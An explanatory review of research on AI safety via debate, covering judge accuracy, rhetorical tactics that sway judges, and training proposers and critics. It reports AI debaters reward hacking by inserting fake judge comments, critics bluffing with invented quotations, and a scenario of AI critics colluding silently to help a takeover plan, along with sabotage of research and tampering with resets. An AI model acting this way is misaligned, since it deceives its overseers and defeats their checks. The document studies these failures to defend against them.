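Both teams also tried AI judges. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o play the role of their human participants, based on their age, politics, COVID-19 views and other characteristics. In these roles, it judged correctly after 77.3% of debates, or 78.5% when the debaters knew the judge's profile. The human participants judged correctly after 70.1% of debates, and GPT-4o without a role after 69.8%.

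They suggest that such judges could help supervise advanced AI, but a higher score makes them less useful as stand-ins for people, because a faithful imitation would also repeat people's mistakes. The role-playing judges agreed with the human verdicts on the same debates 66% of the time. Two judges with these accuracies would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated, so the roles evidently captured little of what causes real people's mistakes.

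In *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, AI judges without an assigned belief mostly had the facts right beforehand, and debate affected them unpredictably. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (not a statistically significant change), and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Among models instructed to hold a false general view, debate corrected none as much as it corrected people. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most, from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1%.

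The researchers instructed the models to judge from the assigned perspective, but also to revise it if they had good reason to. A model that kept the false view may simply have been following the first instruction, and the researchers acknowledge that this could explain part of the result.

### Four tactics in detective stories

The GPT-4o debaters in the COVID-19 experiment relied mostly on conflicting evidence and hardly ever tried to build rapport or appeal to empathy. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) deliberately had debaters use rhetorical tactics to test whether the tactics would mislead people.

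They took four detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious. In one story, a diamond necklace vanishes during a party. The culprit is a guest whose pointed heels leave dents in the carpet, and the innocent suspect is a colonel with large coat pockets. The judges did not read the story, only six turns of debate in which each side presented the facts that suited it, made its accusation, and then answered the other's. Debaters could interpret the evidence as they liked but were told not to invent any.

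The table describes the four tactics and shows how far each one moved verdicts towards the side that used it, in percentage points.

| Tactic | What the debater does | Shift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Keeps returning to the facts from its opening and fits later points around them | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Relies on a faulty pattern of reasoning, such as a false dilemma or a straw man | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
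| Jargon | Uses legal or forensic terms that add nothing | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Uses more words than it needs, and gives an extra supporting reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

Each tactic was used by the side arguing for the truth in some debates and by the side arguing for the falsehood in others, but never by both at once. Including four debates without any tactics, there were 68 in total. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if the tactic swayed at least one of six AI judges toward the side using it and turned none away, so the selection favored the tactics. Then 369 people each judged one debate and earned a bonus if they named the culprit.

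To estimate the overall effect, the researchers modelled the chance that the judge picks the first speaker as

$$P(\text{first speaker}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta X),$$

where $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a probability, and $X$ is $+1$ if the first speaker uses a tactic, $-1$ if the second does and $0$ if neither does. They estimated $\alpha = 0.448$ and $\beta = 0.366$. The first speaker therefore wins 69.3% of the time when using a tactic and 52.0% when facing one, and the effect of a tactic is half of the difference,

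$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(\alpha+\beta) - \sigma(\alpha-\beta)\big] \approx 8.6$$

percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. None of the four tactics had a significant effect on its own, because only 72 to 76 people saw each one. Nor is there any sign that some worked better than others.

The 8.6-point average combines very different results for the two speakers. In the plain debates, the first speaker won 70.8% of the time. When the second speaker used a tactic, that fell to 49.7%, a gain of about 21 points for the second speaker. When the first speaker used one, the first speaker won 66.9% of the time, slightly less than with no tactic. The difference between the speakers may be due to chance, since only 72 people judged plain debates, but it makes the average an unreliable guide to any particular debate.

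Two features of the design may have exaggerated the effect. The verbose debaters gave one more reason, so some judges may have responded to that reason rather than to the length. Judges also identified the culprit only about half the time, whether or not the debaters used tactics. People who can learn so little from the evidence may be unusually easy to influence with style.

A shift of this size could still do a lot of damage. If only the liar uses the trick, a judge's accuracy falls from 55% to about 46.4%. In the earlier model of how training changes a debater's odds of being honest, 400 rounds with a judge who is right 55% of the time produce a debater that is honest 98% of the time, compared with only 5% when the judge's accuracy is 46.4%.

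The honest debater could copy the trick. If the two effects cancelled out, the judge would be back at 55%, but training would have taught both debaters a style that works equally well for any conclusion.

### An opponent who could not object

Liu and colleagues gave the opponent no chance to respond to the rhetorical tactic. They first generated a plain debate, then rewrote the accusation and rebuttal of the side that was to use the tactic and left the other side's words unchanged. The opponent was therefore answering the plain argument, which the judge never saw. In a real debate, the opponent can tell the judge that an argument rests on a false dilemma or that its forensic terms mean nothing.

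This meant that a change in the verdicts could only come from the rewritten turns. But it also meant that the experiment measured the effect of a trick that nobody challenged. The paper's title, which calls debate "compromised", claims more than that. The experiment did not test what happens when a live opponent can respond. The opponent might recognise the tactic and point it out, or might prefer to use its words to discuss the evidence. The judge might not believe the accusation, and a dishonest opponent could make the same accusation against a plain argument.

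It also doesn't show whether models would discover such tactics on their own, because the researchers told them what to do. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests they might, at least with AI judges. In that study, a model arguing without an opponent learned to insert remarks such as "The judge is convinced".

### Who noticed

After giving their verdicts, the judges answered questions about bias in the debate. Of those who had read a manipulated debate, 55% said they had noticed bias, compared with 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% correctly named the side that used a tactic, and 11% named both the side and the tactic. People who said they were familiar with a tactic were just as likely as others to side with the debater who used it.

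The 88 people who correctly identified the side using the trick had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognising the trick may have protected them, or they may have rejected that side for other reasons and then, when asked, described it as the biased one. Spotting the trick gave them a reason to discount the argument, but they were no better at working out who took the necklace (52% against 51%), because the trick supported the truth as often as the falsehood.

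Among the many judges who explained their verdicts, those who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. In the necklace story, where the clue was the heel marks, the figures were 85% and 25%, and many of the judges who chose wrongly had focused on the colonel's pockets. Relying on physical evidence helped judges choose the right suspect in some stories, but it did not make them immune to style. They sided with the manipulative debater 69% of the time, at least as often as the other judges.

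The most promising results came from the smallest group, nine judges who based their verdict on an inconsistency in a story or in someone's testimony. All nine were right. Eight of them had read a manipulated debate, and only two of the eight sided with the debater who used the tactic, compared with 63% of the other judges. But all nine had judged the same story, which was also the easiest. In it, a mother claims that her missing son left his packed lunch at home, but the lunch is in his school locker. The other stories may not have contained a contradiction, in which case looking for one wouldn't have helped.

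### Juries, confidence and checklists

In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) warn of judge hacking, in which a debater wins by exploiting the judge's mistakes. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, they argue on theoretical grounds that systematic mistakes could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce this risk. A trick that fools one juror may fail on another if the jurors differ.

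A jury can make the effect of a rhetorical trick worse, because voting helps only when each juror is right more than half of the time. If a trick lowers the accuracy of each of eleven independent jurors from 55% to about 46%, the accuracy of their majority vote falls further, from 63% to 40%.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments* provides some evidence from people. The researchers sorted participants who had judged the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes, though the members of each group had voted separately. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident votes raised the figure after the debate to 65.3%, which was the best result in the study but only two groups more than with a simple majority.

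The composition of the group mattered far more. When most members had started with the true general view, the majority was right 83.3% of the time after the debate, compared with 41.7% when most had started with the false one. Weighting the votes raised the lower figure only to 44.4%. Developers cannot rely on picking jurors with true beliefs, because they may not know which beliefs are true on the questions that matter, but they can at least avoid choosing people who are likely to share the same misconception.

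Discussion did not help human jurors. After a debate, 127 people talked it over in small groups for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another version, each person discussed the debate with two AI models, and the human participants' accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

The effect of discussion on AI jurors depended on whether they were alike. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in mixed panels, where each of seven jurors was given a personality and a model picked at random from a pool of five. It fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Among three copies, a juror who alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a juror who alone held the wrong answer. Because the mixed panels differed in both model and personality, the researchers could not tell which had helped.

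Another remedy is to discard the verdicts that judges are unsure about. This worked well in *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, where human judges were right 61.3% of the time overall but 74.0% of the time when they reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. They were right 75.0% of the time when they reported at least 85, but only 27.6% of verdicts met that threshold. Confidence predicted accuracy even better in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, where judges could rely on verified quotations.

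In the detective debates, the same filter would have failed. The most confident judges, who rated themselves 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale, were right less than half the time. Each additional point of confidence raised the odds of siding with the manipulative debater by an estimated 19%, though this was barely significant. Confidence seems to be informative when judges have solid evidence, but developers would need to test this on questions with known answers before relying on it. In training, the filter might even backfire, since debaters would get no reward for hesitant verdicts and would have more reason to make the judge feel certain.

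Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist, as some legal scholars have proposed for courts. Before reaching a verdict, the judge would assess the evidence for each side, the logic of its argument and its answers to objections. The nine judges who looked for inconsistencies are an encouraging precedent, but they did so unprompted and may differ from people following a checklist.

In the first and larger wave of that study, freelancers who had the list of questions written by GPT-4 did slightly worse than those without it (72% against 74%). Recchia and colleagues think that some followed the list mechanically instead of thinking about the answer. Checking for consistency also wouldn't expose a misleading selection of true facts, because those facts can be perfectly consistent.

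An opposing debater may protect judges better than anything they could do alone. Accurate flags greatly reduced the chatbot's influence in the experiment by Smith and colleagues. Researchers could test whether a debater provides the same protection by repeating the detective experiment with an opponent who reads the rewritten argument before replying. Some opponents would have to make false accusations of manipulation, so that judges could not succeed by believing every accusation.

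## What happens when critics are trained to win

In the experiments with human judges, the AI debaters followed instructions or picked the most persuasive of several drafts. The original proposal goes further by training the debaters on the judge's verdicts. This training could make critics better at exposing misleading arguments or at misleading the judge.

### Why a reward for winning should make critics speak up

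Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that a critic may recognise a flaw without stating it. A reward for winning gives the critic a reason to state it. Suppose the judge rejects an answer with probability $s$ if the critic attacks it and $u$ if the critic lets it pass. If the critic earns one point whenever the judge rejects the answer, attacking gains it

$$s-u$$

points on average. For a real flaw that the judge can check, $s$ might be 0.9 and $u$ 0.3, so the critic gains 0.6 by speaking up. Over many debates it learns to attack such answers, and the proposer, the AI that gives the answers, learns to avoid them.

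The same formula can reward a false accusation. If an invented flaw raises the judge's chance of rejecting a sound answer from 5% to 15%, the critic gains 0.1. The critic gains nothing from a true criticism that the judge cannot follow. It may also keep quiet about an obvious flaw if silence brings it some benefit outside the game, such as a favour from the AI it is checking.

### A proposer, a critic and a weaker judge

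Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tests this kind of training on competition mathematics. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task. Each round of training works as follows.

1. The proposer, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, writes a solution.
2. The critic, which is the same model with different instructions, reads the solution and criticises it.
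3. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and decides whether the final answer is right. It votes eight times. If six votes accept the answer, the proposer earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
4. Training adjusts the shared model in both roles. The judge never changes.

The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon passed it. For comparison, the researchers trained a proposer without a critic, and another that was rewarded for matching the known correct answers.

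They measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient. If the judge accepts $a$ correct answers and $c$ wrong ones, and rejects $b$ wrong answers and $d$ correct ones, the coefficient is

$$\frac{ab-cd}{\sqrt{(a+c)(a+d)(b+c)(b+d)}}.$$

It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no connection with the truth.

Without a critic, the judge's coefficient fell steadily. The proposer's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked early and then declined. The proposer had learned to add comments to its solutions that were made to look as if they came from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

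With a critic, the judge's coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy stayed near its peak. The table shows each method's highest accuracy on new problems.

| Source of the proposer's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the truth:

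$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}\approx 0.45.$$

A gain of two points is small, and it is based on only three runs without a critic, four with one, and one run on correct answers. It probably matters more that accuracy did not collapse. Developers who lack the correct answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that still works if they train for too long.

Simpler changes to the judge's task did not have this effect. When the judge compared two solutions side by side, the proposer hacked it faster. When the proposer had to write in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell. Hacking may be so easy to learn because a trick that fools the judge on one problem often works on the next, while a piece of mathematics may not. Consistent with this, the rewards proposers earned from the judge carried over to new problems better than the rewards they earned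 for correct answers.

### How the critic hacked the judge

The critic could also exploit the judge's preference for long arguments. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem. According to DeepMind's post about the work, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducting reward for any excess. The limit also makes subtle flaws harder to explain, so the judge may sometimes miss them.

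Under the limits, the critic often pointed out steps the proposer had skipped. It also complained about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. These complaints seldom won a majority of the judge's votes but sometimes won one or two.

By default, the researchers told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth and who should confirm a correct solution. In another version of the instructions, they asked for the strongest possible evidence against the solution. After training, critics behaved the same way with either set of instructions. They often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end.

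The scoring explains why the request for honesty made no difference. Suppose all eight votes would accept a correct solution. A critic that confirms the solution gets no reward, but one whose complaint changes a single vote gets 0.125. The request affects what the critic tries at first, but it doesn't increase the reward for conceding, so its influence fades over thousands of rounds.

Bad instructions can lose their effect during training for the same reason. When the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers, it learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual, because solving the problem was the easier way to win. But when they weakened the judge and told the critic to mislead it, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training because the judge believed them.

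The weakened judge could not reason before answering and had to give its verdict in fewer than 50 words. It was easily swayed, and even critics that were not told to mislead relied mostly on bluffs with it. They invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, using bold type and capitals for emphasis.

Letting the proposer reply helped a good deal, although replies had barely affected verdicts in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, whose critics were mostly sincere. The weakened judge became more reliable, and the proposer was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no reply. But the proposer's replies fell short of reasoned argument, using the same capitals and bold type and accusing the critic in turn.

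In its post, DeepMind defends letting the critic lie on the grounds that developers keep only the proposer's first answer after training. It compares the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case regardless of guilt, and counts the method as working if the proposer ends up giving correct answers. This makes sense for training the proposer, but it abandons the idea of a critic that shows people how an argument misleads them. Someone who read these critiques would have to check every quotation. The researchers list the critic's cruder tricks among the main limitations of the work.

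The researchers also tried rewarding the critic based on the correct answers. A critic rewarded for judging solutions correctly learned to do so fairly well, but one rewarded for persuading the judge to reach the right verdict improved only slowly. The critic could evidently recognise more than it could get the judge to accept, perhaps because the judge changed its verdict too rarely or its verdicts were too noisy to learn from.

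### Other attempts at training debaters

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* contrasts its results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, who also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker AI judge. Their proposer became more accurate too, but their judge became worse, increasingly rejecting correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In the longer version of the debate, it first agreed that the solution seemed correct, then attacked it in its final message, when the proposer could no longer answer.

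The proposer kept improving because its training depends on whether correct solutions earn more reward than wrong ones. Suppose that a judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and that the critic's attacks reduce these figures to 20% and 5%. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, which would mislead a person who relied on its verdicts, but a correct solution is still four times as likely as a wrong one to earn a reward.

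The DeepMind researchers think the easier problems in the other experiment explain part of the difference. The model could already solve most of them, so Wells and colleagues had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement. Word limits may explain more of the difference. The critic could speak last in both experiments, so speaking last cannot fully explain it.

Earlier work assigned each debater an answer to defend. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to debate questions about stories that the judge could not read, as Anthropic had in a project it described in 2023. Training raised the judge's accuracy by about 4 percentage points. When they trained a lone consultant to persuade the judge, accuracy did not improve. Since half of the debaters had to defend a wrong answer, the experiment tested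 whether training makes debates more informative, but it could not show whether debaters would learn to choose correct answers.

Training may not be what makes critics useful. Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment (2026) studied this by selecting among drafts, which is a cheap substitute for training. For each problem, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, and had a weaker model score every exchange. They then calculated what would happen if each debater always used the best of $n$ random drafts. In a pool of $N$ drafts, the one with rank $k$, counting from the worst, comes out on top with probability

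$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^{n}-\left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^{n}.$$

For the best of 50 drafts and $n=10$, this is about 18%, so the pressure to win is noticeable but much weaker than in a long training run.

Without a critic, selecting the solutions the judge liked best made answers to programming problems less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this, even though the critic only followed instructions. Selecting the critic's most effective critiques added no measurable benefit. Replies helped with programming and with puzzles about coloured grids, but lowered accuracy on formal proofs. The main experiments used only 28 questions, and the critics could not think before they wrote. They sometimes announced and retracted several flaws before finding a real one, by which time the judge was likely to distrust them.

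In the DeepMind experiment, by contrast, preliminary runs with a critic that did not learn were no better than runs with no critic, and the researchers concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. Li and colleagues likewise found that agents learned to get past a fixed critic. A proposer can learn over many problems what a fixed critic misses, and a method that picks among drafts for one problem at a time cannot detect that learning.

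All of these judges were AI models. A person would probably not fall for a comment that poses as the judge's own words, and capitals might stop swaying a person sooner than a model. People may also have weaknesses that no AI judge shares, and a critic trained on human verdicts would learn to exploit them. DeepMind expects people to design the rules and audit the results in future, but AI judges to supply most rewards, because a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens (pieces of words). Under that plan, the evidence from AI judges is relevant to training, but it is much weaker evidence that trained critics would help a person see through a manipulative argument.

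### Critics that stay silent

A critic may fail to object because its training gave it too little incentive to. Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) built such a critic from a small Llama model. They first trained it to agree with false statements about health while remaining critical on other subjects. Then they rewarded it for detecting lies and measured how quickly it stopped agreeing with the false health statements.

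The critic always earned 1 point for exposing a health lie. If it agreed with the lie, the judge noticed with probability $c$ and gave it nothing, and otherwise gave it 1 point by mistake. On average, speaking up therefore gained it

$$1-(1-c)=c.$$

Before this training, the critic detected 8% of health lies, compared with 56% for the original model. Trained with a perfect judge ($c=1$), it reached 74% after 6,380 steps and was still improving. A critic that had never learned to stay silent levelled off near 90%. The gap between the two critics was wider with weaker judges. Exposing the lie was always the best strategy, but with a weak judge the critic gained little by learning to do it.

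Brown and colleagues also trained pairs of debaters with instructions to answer badly on health questions. Longer debates slowed the recovery on those questions, mostly because improvements on other subjects stopped carrying over to health. When half of the training questions were about health, performance on health and other questions improved at the same rate. The researchers had at first suspected that the debaters were colluding, but the debaters agreed with each other less on health questions than on others. An AI that seems to be hiding an ability may instead have had too little training on the relevant kind of question.

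The way developers define good performance can also leave a critic with no reason to look for flaws. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) considers a critic that tries to do as well as possible in the worst case, which is that every proposal is correct. The critic then loses all $T$ rounds whatever it does, so by this standard a silent critic is as good as a diligent one. The paper gets better results from minimising regret, which measures how much worse a debater did than it could have done in the same circumstances. Silence causes regret only when there was a flaw the critic could have exposed.

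#### Deliberate collusion

Karnofsky describes a more worrying reason a critic might stay silent. In this scenario, an AI proposes a plan that would eventually put AI systems in control. A critic notices this but also sees that those systems could reward it later for keeping quiet, so it gives up a little reward now to help the plan succeed.

The AIs might do this because they share a goal, such as increasing the total reward of all AI systems. They might exchange hidden messages and find a way to make their promises believable. They might even cooperate without communicating, each expecting the other to reason as it does, which philosophers call acausal trade. Karnofsky considers it an open question how likely any of this is. Much depends on whether an AI's goals are about itself, since an AI that wants reward only for itself has no reason to give any up for other AIs unless it expects them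 to help it in return.

His main remedy is to make the critics differ.

- In incentives: some critics earn reward for the best argument that another AI is deceptive, and others for simply stating whether it is.
- In ability: critics vary in size and computing power, and some lack random facts.
- In access: some critics can inspect another model's internal states, while others see only part of its output.

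An AI trying to get a dangerous plan approved needs every critic that notices the danger to stay silent. Suppose each of 20 critics has a 10% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. If they are copies that all decide alike, the chance is still 10%. Varying the critics raises the chance towards 88%, but people then have to decide whether to believe one critic when the other 19 have raised no objection.

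Karnofsky does not think the system has to be airtight, because even a small increase in the chance of being caught could make deception much less attractive. A more pessimistic reply is that this works only if supervisors rarely punish honest behaviour by mistake. Let $G$ be what an AI gains from successful deception and $L$ what it loses when supervisors think they have caught it. If they catch deception with probability $p$ and wrongly punish honesty with probability $f$, honesty pays better when

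$$(p-f)\,L>(1-p)\,G.$$

With $p=5\%$ and no mistakes, the penalty must exceed 19 times the gain. With $f=4\%$, it must exceed 95 times the gain, and once $f$ reaches 5%, no penalty is large enough. This condition is hard to meet because false alarms can easily outnumber true ones when deception is rare. Supervisors also punish only the deceptions they catch, so the AI may learn to avoid those and keep the ones that are harder to detect. In the pessimistic view, the worst case is AIs that care about AI systems in general and cooperate acausally with all of them. Limiting those AIs' abilities may be the only promising remedy.

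DeepMind's post accepts that debate gives accurate verdicts only if both AIs try as hard as they can to win. It therefore proposes starting debate training early, with models that are not yet misaligned enough to collude, and relying on the training to keep them that way. This approach would not help a developer who already suspects a model and wants to check it with debate.

### Rules that make AIs check one another

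In economics, mechanism design is the study of rules that lead self-interested participants to do what the designer wants. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) apply it to AI agents whose goals and abilities are unknown in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. One of their examples can easily be adapted to two critics.

The critics examine an answer that has an even chance of being sound. If it is sound, neither sees a flaw. If it is flawed, exactly one of them sees the flaw, and each is equally likely to be the one. Both would prefer to approve the answer in any case. No one else can check it, so the rules score each critic's report against the other's, using

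$$2p-\sum_k p_k^2.$$

Here the $p_k$ are the probabilities that an honest critic making this report would assign to the other critic's possible reports, and $p$ is the probability it would assign to the other's actual report. A critic that sees a flaw assigns probability 1 to the other seeing none, while a critic that sees no flaw assigns probability 2/3 to the same event.

| What the critic sees | Average score if honest | Average score if dishonest |
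|---|---|---|
| A flaw | 1 | 7/9 |
| No flaw | 5/9 | 1/3 |

In both cases a critic gains 2/9 by being honest if the other critic is honest too. The rules also cancel out each critic's wish to approve the answer and forbid any action that the two reports do not support. Multiplying the scores by a large enough number makes honesty the best policy whatever the critics prefer.

This requires the designer to know what each critic believes about the other. It also doesn't rule out collusion. If both critics always report that they see no flaw, each scores 7/9, more than the 2/3 each would average if both were honest. Either could score 1 by breaking the agreement and reporting a flaw, so they would need some way to trust each other. A promise to return the favor later, which Karnofsky describes, could provide that trust. And a critic that broke the agreement would gain by reporting a flaw whether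 or not it had seen one.

Another of their mechanisms uses disagreement between two AIs to measure the AIs' biases. Suppose both AIs have to estimate a number, and one is biased toward an estimate that is 1 too high and the other toward one that is 1 too low. The designer knows that the biases are opposite but not how large they are. The mechanism rewards each AI according to the difference between the two estimates, in a way that cancels its bias. Under one choice of settings, both estimates are off by 0.1 instead of 1, and the designer can make the errors as small as desired. However, the designer has to know exactly how one bias depends on the other, and developers are unlikely to know this about real models.

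Bergemann and colleagues also show that a weak monitor can control a stronger AI, even if the monitor is biased in a way the designer doesn't know. The designer limits which reward schemes the monitor can choose, so that the monitor's best choice leads the stronger AI to act correctly. The monitor still has to see how the stronger AI is biased, for example by reading its reasoning.

Other researchers borrow methods that governments use against cartels. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes that contracts for teams of AI-controlled machines pay an agent for reporting collusion and hide its identity from the others. The paper proves that rational agents would always report, even if their partners threatened a penalty, and that the scheme resists false reports. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) adds audits, dedicated informers and leniency for agents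 that confess. It warns that AIs could hide messages in ordinary-looking text and adapt faster than the people who make the rules.

These results are mostly proofs about agents that respond to rewards exactly as the theory assumes. Scoring reports against one another also has some experimental support. Bergemann and colleagues cite work by Qiu and colleagues in which training on such scores recovered most of the accuracy a model lost when researchers trained it to deceive.

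### When several AIs share the checking

Critics can also fail to check an answer even when they have no incentive to keep quiet. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan and colleagues studied cooperative teams of AI agents on software and consulting tasks. Each agent had received ordinary alignment training, but the teams acted less safely than a single agent. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in bystanders who leave it to someone else to help. Agents in teams checked less, and they more often ignored the problems they found or passed them on.

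Group chats and mutual critique did not reliably solve this, which is discouraging for any plan that simply adds more critics. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Debate has an advantage here because it assigns one AI to find what is wrong and rewards it for doing so. A panel of 20 critics could lose that advantage if each assumed another would look for problems.

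### From a good game to an honest system

Even without these weaknesses, a debate game would not by itself show that an AI is safe to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out what else a developer would have to show about the research agent in its offline datacentre. The table gives the four main claims and the state of the evidence for each.

| Claim | Support so far | Main gaps |
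|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the model to play the game nearly as well as possible | Proofs that good strategies exist within realistic computing limits, and tests of whether learning has levelled off | Whether ordinary training finds those strategies, and whether the model avoids some of them on purpose |
| A model that plays this well answers correctly nearly all of the time | Proofs about debate protocols | Whether real arguments are stable, and whether human verdicts are free of systematic errors |
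| The model stays as accurate in use as it was in training | Training that continues during use | Evidence that developers have set this up properly |
| A few mistakes cannot cause serious harm | Isolation, regular resets and repeated checks of each paper | Evidence that the model cannot coordinate its mistakes |

#### Playing the game well

The DeepMind experiment provides some evidence on the first claim. The researchers played earlier and later versions of the proposer and critic against each other, and both roles seemed to stop improving after about 40% of training. There was no clear sign that the players were cycling through the same strategies. But accuracy levelled off below the level reached by training on correct answers, and the researchers do not know why. Training may have settled on strategies that were not the best, or the best strategies against this judge may not have been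 fully accurate.

UK AISI had a different game in mind, prover-estimator debate, in which one side assigns probabilities to the other's subclaims. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou trained AI agents to play it on questions about long texts. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but still report misaligned incentives in practice.

UK AISI also has early ideas for detecting exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids certain strategies. For example, a developer could hold one debater fixed and keep training the other against it, or use a trusted model to estimate how much reward a wider search would find. The experiment by Brown and colleagues suggests that a weak judge makes the problem worse, even when the model has no plan to resist its training.

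#### Why good play should mean correct answers

Nobody can check a superhuman system's answers against the truth, so the sketch supports the second claim indirectly. It describes an imaginary debate that explores every argument and counter-argument and asks a human judge about each one at the end. A developer would have to show that ordinary debates give nearly the same results as this imaginary debate, and that its results are nearly always right.

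The first part has been proved for prover-estimator debate, but only for stable arguments, whose conclusions survive small errors. UK AISI left the box for evidence of stability blank. The second part fails if debaters can build convincing arguments for false conclusions, for instance by changing what a word means from one branch to another. Cross-examination guards against this, but prover-estimator debate does not include it.

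The second part also depends on human judges who make few systematic mistakes. People could not give every verdict, so in practice an AI would imitate the judges, and a developer would also need evidence that the imitation is accurate. UK AISI expects getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts. It suggests, among other things, giving judges better tools and letting debaters block questions that people are likely to get wrong.

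#### Keeping mistakes harmless

The last claim depends on a calculation. Suppose that sabotaging a research paper takes three bad actions, and that the agent takes 200 actions per paper with an error rate of 0.1%. It then averages 0.2 errors per paper. If errors are independent, about one paper in 900 contains three or more. But if the agent deliberately makes three errors in some papers and none in the rest, the same error rate allows it to sabotage one paper in 15. This calculation assumes that any error could be as harmful as possible, so a developer would have to show that sabotage takes more bad actions than the agent could fit into a single run.

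Resetting the datacentre between papers is supposed to stop the agent from planning across runs. According to the sketch, the agent might still interfere with the reset, or separate copies might coordinate without communicating because they reason alike. The agent could also mislead people gradually, with statements that are never quite false and the judge does not penalise. Where a single mistake could be catastrophic, the last two claims fail because further training comes too late to undo the harm.

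*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more broadly to alignment safety cases, including work in this tradition. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation have long used safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The paper argues that AI safety cases share the name but mostly justify systems that developers have already built. The debate sketch includes continued training and checks during use, but it starts from a finished game and works back to the assumptions that would make it safe.
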